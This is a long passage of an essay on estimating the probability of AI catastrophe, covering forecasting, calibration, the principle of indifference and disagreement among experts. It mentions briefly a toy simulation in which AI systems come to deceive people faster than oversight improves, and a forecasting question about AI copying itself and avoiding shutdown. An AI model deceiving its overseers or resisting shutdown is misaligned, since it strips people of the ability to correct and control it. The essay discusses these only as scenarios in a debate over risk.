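Two months after the essay, Cowen asked people worried about AI for a mathematical model. He told the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that they needed to make a more convincing case. COVID-19 and climate change both have models whose assumptions critics can examine and test against data. Cowen said 20 years of serious discussion hadn't produced one for AI.

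In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, one person answered the challenge by pointing to Carlsmith's report. Another had built a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Cowen agreed with its creator that it was cool but not actual evidence. A third person thought any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge" at this stage, because nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what preferences an AGI would have.

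The third person's view is closer to Cowen's original essay than Cowen's own request for a model was. If the long-term effects of AI are unforeseeable, a model can't reveal them. His request makes more sense as a demand for clarity, since a model at least shows which assumptions produce the conclusion. That demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, because nobody had a tested model in which advanced AI turns out safe either.

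By September 2026, Cowen was challenging worried people to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that most of the investment advice he gets from them is optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this might kill everyone. Only the first belief is much use to an investor, because nobody can collect on a bet that pays after human extinction. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worried side that its financial advice looks so much like the optimists'. Markets therefore can't easily settle whether powerful AI will be safe, though a rise in AI shares is evidence against the view that AI is a bubble.

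### Unknown details and unfounded worries

In a 2026 video, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi applied the logic of MacIntyre's story about the wheel to AI. She argued that nobody can say exactly how machines would build machines smarter than us, because anyone who could would already have done it. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern about AI becoming smarter than people.

Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this argument would apply equally well to every future technology, because the only fact about AI it relies on is that the machine doesn't exist yet. If the argument were sound, economists could not forecast growth, which depends mostly on technology that nobody has invented yet, and physicists would have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt in August 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible.

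Hattiangadi could reply that the physicists already had the central discovery, while people forecasting superhuman AI don't. That would be a better argument, but it is about how close the technology is and has to rest on evidence about AI.

Her argument counts against people who are sure that superhuman AI will arrive by 2030, but it can't show that superhuman AI won't arrive by then. Having no basis for calling something likely doesn't give us a basis for calling it unlikely. A reader of Mowshowitz's reply made the same point about Cowen, arguing that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists more optimistic. Cowen's essay is therefore a fair criticism of a 95% estimate of doom, but the same uncertainty is a reason to raise an estimate of 0.01%.

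### Ignorance and even odds

If uncertainty pulls everyone towards the middle, it may seem to pull them to 50%. Alexander's reply to Cowen includes a rule like this. A person who knows nothing should answer 50% when asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words Alexander made up. He argues that anyone who gives a different number is relying on something other than their uncertainty and should explain what it is.

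The rule works for bloxors but can't be applied to extinction in the same way. Philosophers call the general idea the principle of indifference, which is that you should give all the possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

| How someone divides the outcomes | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives or dies out | 50% |
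| Ten scenarios, one of which is extinction | 10% |
| Any number of survivors from 0 to 8 billion | about 1 in 8 billion |

All three rows apply the same rule to the same state of ignorance. The third gives extinction a probability near zero only because it counts "nobody survives" as one outcome and "5,000,000,001 people survive" as another. Someone who prefers the first row needs a reason to count exactly two outcomes, and a person who knew nothing at all couldn't have such a reason.

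Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose we know only that a technology will take between 10 and 100 years. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, there is an 11% chance that it will take less than 20 years. But the same range also means that progress will average between 1% and 10% of the work each year, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is 56%. Two forecasters who know equally little can therefore make very different forecasts, depending on whether they treat all times or all speeds as equally likely.

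Giving 50% to every uncertain claim also leads to contradictions. If someone gives a 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 and a 50% chance that it will do so by 2100, they imply that there is no chance of it happening between 2050 and 2100, because the second period includes the first. Nobody who started from ignorance would mean to rule that out.

The principle of indifference is reliable when the possibilities are alike. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six identical plaster busts of Napoleon. Nobody knows which, so it makes sense to give each the same chance. Survival and extinction aren't alike, and we know a good deal about both. People have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but nobody has built anything more intelligent than people in every respect. Both facts are relevant to our starting estimate, and neither is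 a reason to set it at 50%.

Alexander bases his own estimate of 33% on his view of the arguments, not on the 50% rule. He mainly uses the rule to show that "we have no idea" can't support a very low number. He is right about that, but ignorance can't support a high or intermediate number either.

### Keeping such numbers out of policy

If we know too little to justify any particular probability, perhaps governments should make policy without one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Unlike Deutsch, they don't reject probabilities for such events in principle. They think current estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have no good basis, and that a government needs a good basis before it restricts people's freedom.

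Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. One is an inductive estimate, which is based on similar past events. Car insurers use records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these can be used to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

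A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the world works. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact must be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments respond to it, and we have no comparable theory of either.

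That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
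| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and even among the AI experts, forecasts in the top quarter are at least 48 times those in the bottom quarter. According to the tournament's report, few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

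We usually choose between forecasters who disagree by looking at their records, but the tournament's more accurate short-term forecasters had no distinctive view of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't tell from a record whether someone overestimates very rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is the better forecaster, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F score better with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

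This is because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and usually not by much. On average, these errors worsen G's score by about 0.000025 points per forecast on the logarithmic scale, far less than luck changes anyone's score.

These numbers are huge because F and G forecast different events in the example. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on the 99% where they agree, so most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if the questions covered only events with a true chance below 1%. Large errors take even fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that result had only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right. So people can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks if they ask enough questions about rare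 events.

However, nobody has asked hundreds of independent questions that resemble the question of extinction from AI, and someone who judges the risk of a dam failure well may judge the risk of extinction badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore still holds in practice, but the reason is a shortage of relevant questions, not the mathematics of scoring.

They also think the available estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. These are plausible reasons to suspect the estimates, but they don't show how large the error is.

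The size of a risk estimate can greatly affect policy. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economics paper on how much society should spend to reduce the danger, notes that US agencies often value an average American's life at around $10 million or more when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. Removing a 0.01% risk is worth only $1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government will take drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, because someone guessed 1% instead of 0.01%.

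### Whether a government can do without a number

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned their claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk, since it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed but asked why policies shouldn't also have to meet that standard if the risk is high.

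Narayanan and Kapoor would say that those who want restrictions bear the greater burden of proof. In a liberal democracy, a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and a disputed guess doesn't meet that standard. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, and it would hold even if the guess turned out to be right. But governments often restrict people's activities because of uncertain dangers to others, and they also owe a justification to anyone who might die because they did nothing.

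A government that declines to act is also judging the risk, even if its officials never write down a figure. If a safety measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cost 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1%.

Another reader raised a problem that better estimates wouldn't solve. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. With asteroids, it can compare trying to deflect one with doing nothing. With AI, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. The reader thought this made the probabilities useless. To me it seems a better reason to ask different questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is with and without a certain law. A forecaster might be very unsure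 of both numbers and still be fairly confident which is lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe what they see as the median outcome and don't try to quantify probabilities. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and to make society more resilient to shocks. According to a 2025 summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, they still contrast estimates of AI risk with the data that insurers use. In the essay, they also argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This claim is more careful than their 2024 one because it is conditional, but a government still has to judge how likely the condition is.

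The public debate hasn't followed their advice. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a departing Anthropic researcher gave that estimate for the next ten years. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. That figure isn't directly comparable with the AI experts' 3% in the tournament, which was for extinction alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would also give the survey little weight, since they think that asking researchers for a number and publishing the combined result misinforms people. But the survey does show that serious worry is common in the field, even if the 10% isn't reliable.

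### Averaging over the possibilities

A person who can't decide between several estimates can average them. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1%, because alignment is easy, or 20%, because it is hard. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is

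√(0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

The first figure is about seven times the second, so it matters which one people use.

The arithmetic mean is the right average for deciding whether to pay for prevention. If there were 2,000 worlds like ours, and the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% in half of them and 20% in the other half, we would expect about one catastrophe in the first half and about 200 in the second. Someone who doesn't know which half their world is in should therefore put the risk at 201 in 2,000, or 10.05%. If they use the geometric mean, 1.4%, they will spend far too little on prevention.

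This also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report a number near the top, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasts that turn out far too low. As they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean. When the range runs from 0.1% to 20%, the mean is much closer to what most people would call the high end, but reporting it isn't an exaggeration. They reply that a person's true belief, in the ordinary sense, may be closer to the median.

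*"Dissolving" AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed the focus on the arithmetic mean. It looked at arguments like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of several steps. If these probabilities are uncertain, most combinations give a low risk and a few give a very high one. The essay used the geometric mean to describe the typical case and argued that we probably live in one of the low-risk worlds.

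Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| One | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Two | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| Three | 12.5% | 72.9% |

The arithmetic mean is 12.5% and the geometric mean is 2.7%. The risk is below 1% in half the cases, so the essay is right that the average isn't typical. But nearly three-quarters of the total risk comes from the last row, which has only a one-in-eight chance of being the true one, so planning for the typical case leaves out most of the risk.

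The essay is more convincing as an argument for research. Suppose prevention costs 5 units, a catastrophe costs 100, and prevention always works. If we know the risk is 10.05%, we should pay for prevention, and further research would not help. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, we should also pay if we have to decide today. But if we could first find out which risk is correct, we would pay only if it were 20%, and accept an expected loss of 0.1 units if it were 0.1%. The average cost would fall from 5 units to 2.55, so the information is worth up to 2.45 units. Two people who estimate the same average risk can therefore have very different reasons to wait and investigate, provided that waiting is safe and research can establish which risk is correct.

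The arithmetic mean is also less clearly right when the two numbers are different people's estimates. Two forecasters may have seen much of the same evidence and made different mistakes with it. People who combine forecasts sometimes use geometric averages instead, usually of the odds. Choosing how to pool opinions is a separate problem from choosing what to do once you have decided how likely each possibility is.

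The main weakness of averaging is that somebody has to choose the weights. In the example with 0.1% and 20%, the exact value of the low estimate hardly matters. If it were 0.001%, the mean would still be about 10%. But if the 20% estimate should get a weight of 5% instead of 50%, the mean falls to about 1.1%. People who disagreed about the risk will then disagree about the weights, and nobody has a record of similar cases to settle that either.

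Averaging still limits how confident a pessimist can be. Suppose someone's own view of AI implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but they accept that a more hopeful view, on which the chance is 5%, might be right. If they give the hopeful view a weight of 30%, their overall credence should be 68%. To stay at 90% or more, they can give it no more than about 6%. Very confident optimists have the same problem. Someone whose own view implies a risk of 0.1% can't stay below 1% overall if they give the 95% view even 1% weight.

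### Ranges in place of single numbers

People who find any choice of weights arbitrary may prefer to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Instead of one credence, a person has a set of them, such as everything from 0.1% to 20%, and treats none as better than the rest. This differs from being unsure which number in the range is right, because someone who is unsure may still have weights for averaging the numbers, while someone with an imprecise credence has none.

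A range of probabilities can describe what the evidence supports more honestly than a single number. A person might say "50%" both about a fair coin and about a question they don't understand, but for the question they could instead give a range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. A range also avoids the problem with the principle of indifference, because a person who can't decide how to divide the outcomes doesn't have to choose one division.

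But a range is hard to act on. If prevention is worth funding only when the risk is above 5%, a range of 0.1% to 20% doesn't settle whether to fund it. A common proposal is that either choice is then reasonable.

The philosopher Adam Elga gave a well-known objection to this rule. Suppose someone's credence in a claim is a range from 10% to 80%, and they are offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. At 10%, the first bet is worth $12.50 on average, but at 80% it loses $5. The second loses $7.50 at 10% and is worth $10 at 80%. So under the rule, it is reasonable to refuse either bet. But someone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5, because one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10 whether or not the claim is true.

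A defender of ranges can answer that people should consider both bets together and never choose a plan that is certain to do worse than another. That solves the problem when they know both bets will be offered. But if they refuse the first bet and then learn about the second, they can no longer accept the first, and it is unclear whether having refused it should affect what they do now. Someone with a single credence of, say, 40% would take the first bet, which is worth $5 on average, and would be indifferent about the second.

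Another proposal is to prepare for the worst estimate in the range. For AI this means acting as if the risk were 20%, so policy would be based on the highest estimate however little supports it. The proposal can also give contradictory advice when both options are dangerous. If slowing AI down might let a hostile government get it first, preparing for the worst could justify either slowing down or going ahead, depending on which risk is considered. People then have to compare the two risks, which requires some view of which estimates in each range are more likely.

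## How confidence and rationality come apart

A person who gives a range of probabilities for AI catastrophe admits having little evidence for any one number in it. They could also give a single number and say how easily they would change it. "Confident" can describe the number, how firmly someone holds it, or how sure they sound, and arguments about AI often mix these up.

A person with a high credence in a claim gives it a probability close to 100%. If they are confident that the claim is false, they give it a probability close to 0%. A credence is resilient if new evidence would move it little. Displayed confidence is how sure a person sounds, whatever their credence is. A television pundit can sound certain of a forecast he would never bet on, and an engineer may hedge about a bridge she is 99.9% sure will stand.

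### Two coins

Suppose you have never tossed a certain coin and know nothing about how it is weighted, so you treat every possible chance of heads as equally likely. You have tossed another coin 100 times and got 50 heads. For either coin, your credence that the next toss will land heads should be 50%. By Laplace's rule of succession, after h heads in n tosses your credence in another head should be

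(h + 1) / (n + 2)

If each coin now lands heads once, your credence in heads on the next flip rises to 2/3 for the untested coin but only to 52/103 for the tested one.

| | Untested coin | Coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads now | 50% | 50% |
| After one more head | 67% | 50.5% |
| After ten more heads in a row | 92% | 54% |
| Chance now that the next ten tosses all land heads | 9% | 0.15% |

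Resilience makes no difference to a bet on the next toss alone. But ten heads in a row is about 60 times as likely with the untested coin, because that coin may be heavily weighted towards heads, which would affect every toss. Many AI forecasts are like this. Someone who gives low odds to each of ten abilities, without knowing how fast the field is moving, is much more likely to be wrong about most of them at once than if the ten forecasts were independent.

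A rational credence can also be extreme and still be easily overturned by new evidence. If you hold one of ten million lottery tickets, you should be 99.99999% sure that it will lose. If a newspaper then prints your number as the winner, you should be about 99.9% sure that you have won, even if the paper misprints one result in a thousand, because a misprint would almost never produce your number.

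### Rational forecasts and correct ones

A credence is rational if it fits the evidence a person has and they would revise it sensibly as more came in. It doesn't have to be moderate. A lottery ticket holder who puts their chance of winning at 50% because they will either win or lose has a more moderate credence than one who expects to lose, but an irrational one. To go from even odds to 99%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Extreme forecasts about AI are reasonable when the forecaster can point to evidence of about that strength.

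A forecast can be correct without being rational. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) lists his predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain problems even approximate solutions are hard to compute. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, but none came. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, and he was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and it came seven months later. He calls this last forecast "right literally but wrong really" because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

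His 2016 forecast may have been lucky too. It came true in its final year, with help from AI systems that few people foresaw in 2016. A failed forecast can also have been reasonable, as Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction may have been.

### Ranges that miss the truth

Much of the experimental evidence for overconfidence comes from asking people for ranges. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Muehlhauser reports in *Overconfident Pessimism* that such ranges typically contain the right answer only 30–40% of the time. When Soll and Klayman asked for the low end and the high end in separate steps, the figure rose to nearly 60%. This method made people think of reasons why the answer might be low and reasons why it might be high, so their ranges were wider and better centred.

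*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which researchers asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and finally their confidence in the range. With this four-step method, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is much better but still short of 80%.

Expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, to give ranges for figures about both the industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and a novice on the other. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed it about as often as novices' ranges did. An AI researcher's range of dates for a breakthrough may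 likewise be better centred than an outsider's but just as likely to miss.

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern doubt that narrow ranges are evidence of much irrationality. In one experiment they describe, people gave ten ranges that they were supposed to be 90% confident in, then estimated that only about six contained the truth. In another, people's 99% ranges were about as wide as their 75% ranges. Dorst and Mandelkern think people answer such questions as they would in conversation, where a guess has to be informative as well as true. Someone who asks when you are coming to dinner, for example, wants an answer like "around 5:30" because "between 5 and 8", though safer, is useless to them.

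One reader objected that people who understood what a 90% range was, and had a reason to get it right, would still be irrational to give a narrow one. Dorst replied that it is hard to give people such a reason. If an experimenter pays them for having exactly nine of their ten ranges contain the truth, they can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong.

I think Dorst and Mandelkern are probably right about some of the gap between confidence and rationality. A computer scientist who says "50 to 100 years" may be offering an informative guess that she is only 60% sure of. That makes her more reasonable than she sounds, but it doesn't make the guess more reliable, and anyone who treats it as a 90% range when planning will be misled. It is safer to ask her for the probability that the technology arrives within 20 years, because she can't make that answer more informative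 by narrowing the range.

### Trust in people who sound sure

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the last experiment they also thought he had been right more often.

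But people can lose trust in a confident adviser who is plainly wrong. In the first study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the stranger's whole body and who gave a weight range with a confidence level. The confidence level averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong.

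In a second study, Sah and her colleagues withheld the feedback or charged for it. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record when the adviser sounded sure, which is when checking would have been most useful. Listeners get no feedback on forecasts about the year 2100, and almost none on a forecast that something won't happen for 50 years. Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers think overconfident advice is common partly because listeners don't hold advisers to account.

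Forecasters can be honest about their uncertainty without losing their audience. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advice given as a probability or a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a range to a numerical estimate generally made people, if anything, more likely to adopt it over their own. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than very confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow certainty. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next.

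These experiments are mostly about stocks, sports and strangers' weights, so their results may not fully apply to AI. They are still a good reason to ask a confident speaker for a numerical estimate.

### The smoke-filled room

A group can display confidence that none of its members has. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five never reported it, even when it made them cough. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

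Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish, and that each one tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. He thinks people also mistake their worry about what others will think for doubt about whether there is a fire. He expects something similar with AI, where he thinks the signs of danger will always be open to dispute and no event will make it socially safe for everyone to react at once.

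The experiment doesn't fully separate embarrassment from belief. Students who hadn't reported the smoke often said afterwards that they had decided it was something harmless, such as steam, so the others' calm may have made them think a fire was less likely as well as making them less willing to speak. In either case, they gave that calm too much weight. If three people are each copying the other two, their agreement is weaker evidence than the opinion of one person who has gone to look.

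A conference where everyone says human-level AI is decades away could be a room like this. So could a community where everyone looks alarmed, since people can copy alarm too. The comparison also fits AI less well than it once did. In the 2024 survey, a large share of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, so a researcher who admits to worrying no longer stands out.

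### Claude's forecast of the Riemann proof

Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Claude's low number may have been defensible. Laplace's rule, which uses only the problem's history, gives 0.6% a year, or about 0.065% in 40 days, and Claude's figure is close to that. The figure didn't account for recent progress in AI, but 40 days is a short time, and in August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company didn't expect the techniques behind its recent partial result to lead to a proof. How much higher Claude's number should have been depends on whether Claude had any information about the October results.

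The claim about 0.5% is much harder to defend. Häggström reports that the Metaculus estimate was still 2035 a few days before the announcement. If we assume the same chance of a proof every year, a 50% chance by 2035 means about 8% a year, or 0.9% in 40 days. By Claude's standard, the crowd was therefore badly miscalibrated for being too optimistic, even though it turned out to be far too pessimistic.

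To rule out a 0.5% chance of a proof within 40 days by experience alone, a forecaster would want about 600 comparable 40-day periods without one. If each period had a 0.5% chance of success, there would be only a 5% chance of that many failures. There have been about 1,500 such periods since 1859, but AI systems could do serious research mathematics in only the last few. The long record of human failure supports a low starting probability but doesn't make it resilient.

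Claude also missed evidence in the question itself. People seldom ask for the odds of a proof within 40 days unless something has prompted them. If someone were 20 times as likely to ask when a proof existed or was close, a credence of 0.05% should have risen to about 1%, and if they were 200 times as likely, to about 9%. Claude later identified this as its biggest mistake, according to Mowshowitz, who calls its confidence "entirely unearned". Aaronson gave no number at dinner the night before the announcement, but his answer was better because he took into account the partial result that AI had already proved.

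### The market on P versus NP

A rational credence can jump, so the rise in the market on P versus NP, from 5% to over 50% in about a week, wasn't necessarily the opposite mistake to Claude's. If 5% was the right price, there was at most a 10% chance that it would ever reach 50%. Had the chance been higher, the average of the possible later prices would have been above 5%, so the price should have been higher from the start. Tenfold jumps should therefore be uncommon, but one example doesn't show that the traders were irrational.

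They also had evidence besides the Riemann proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different. Whether they differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. It concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Two independent pieces of evidence would justify the rise if each were 4.4 times as likely when somebody is going to resolve P versus NP in time as when nobody is. But these two proofs aren't independent, since both reflect the same improvement in AI, and a warm-up can be much easier than the main problem.

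The prices for different dates suggest that the traders hadn't thought very carefully. With 37 days left in 2026, they put the chance of a verified resolution by the end of the year at 16%, which Mowshowitz thinks was too high. He thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

Some of the public alarm was about a different question. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) quotes people who feared that AI would prove P = NP and so break the encryption that protects banks. The market was about a resolution either way, and most researchers expect that P ≠ NP. If there is a 50% chance of a resolution and a 10% chance that the resolution is P = NP, the chance of a proof that P = NP is only 5%, and such a proof would threaten banks only if it came with a practical algorithm. The recent evidence was mixed. In October, AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than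 P ≠ NP. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said researchers should put "a little more weight" on P = NP.

### Disagreement between equals

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks to work out why (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other 11, who were concerned about AI, were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

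| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap in percentage points shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Not all of that change was due to discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

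Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how quickly it would far surpass people, how often it would have dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species.

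Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would narrow the gap between the groups' credences about catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups' credences were therefore quite resilient, although nobody in either group had a record of forecasting anything similar.

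Many philosophers think people in this position should become less confident. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake, so each should drop to about even odds of being right. If the two groups in the study had treated each other this way, both would have ended up at about 10% (halfway in percentage points) or at 1.7% (halfway between their odds on a logarithmic scale).

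Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. A modest person reasons that cranks also feel sure they are right, so feeling sure is no reason to trust yourself over the experts. Yudkowsky replies that you can look at the arguments and at whether the experts have any incentive to get the answer right. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with economists who said its tight monetary policy was doing enormous damage, and he thinks what happened after the bank changed course in 2013 proved him right. He also suspects that modesty often comes from fear of claiming more status than others will allow, rather than from concern for accuracy.

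Yudkowsky is right that nobody has to defer to a group just because its members are eminent. The restaurant example also depends on knowing that the friends are equally reliable, which nobody knows about the sceptics and the concerned experts. The superforecasters had better records on short-term questions, while the concerned experts had spent more time on AI. But the Bank of Japan is a single success that Yudkowsky chose himself, and an economy gives feedback within a few years. Being free to disagree with the superforecasters doesn't justify being over 90% sure that they are wrong. For that, he needs evidence that their judgement fails on this particular question. They gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, which is some evidence that they underestimate AI, but in the tournament, accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction.

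### Estimates as signs of loyalty

People on each side explain away the other side's estimates. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects several examples. The investor Marc Andreessen calls the pessimists "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism about AI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, attributes the difference to temperament and says he is "mildly depressed". A related charge is that people give high or low estimates to show which group they belong to.

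Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could reflect loyalty to those peers or ordinary learning, since people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something important if they have changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think learning is the more likely explanation but haven't separated the two.

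If participants chose their estimates only to show loyalty to their group, we would expect the gap between the groups to shrink when the participants were anonymous. The study didn't identify them to the public, and the gap was still very large. The sceptics also took the subject seriously despite their low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance. But anonymity is only a partial test, because participants may still have wanted the approval of others in the study, and loyalty can shape what a person sincerely believes.

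Even a proven motive wouldn't settle whether an estimate is right, but it would reduce how much we learn from hearing it. If someone would give the same estimate whatever the evidence was, whether "90%" or "0.1%", we learn nothing about the risk from hearing it and have to go back to the arguments. If ten people took their number from an eleventh, they count as roughly one opinion, which is a reason for some caution about a group of experts recruited through a single network.

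### What helps

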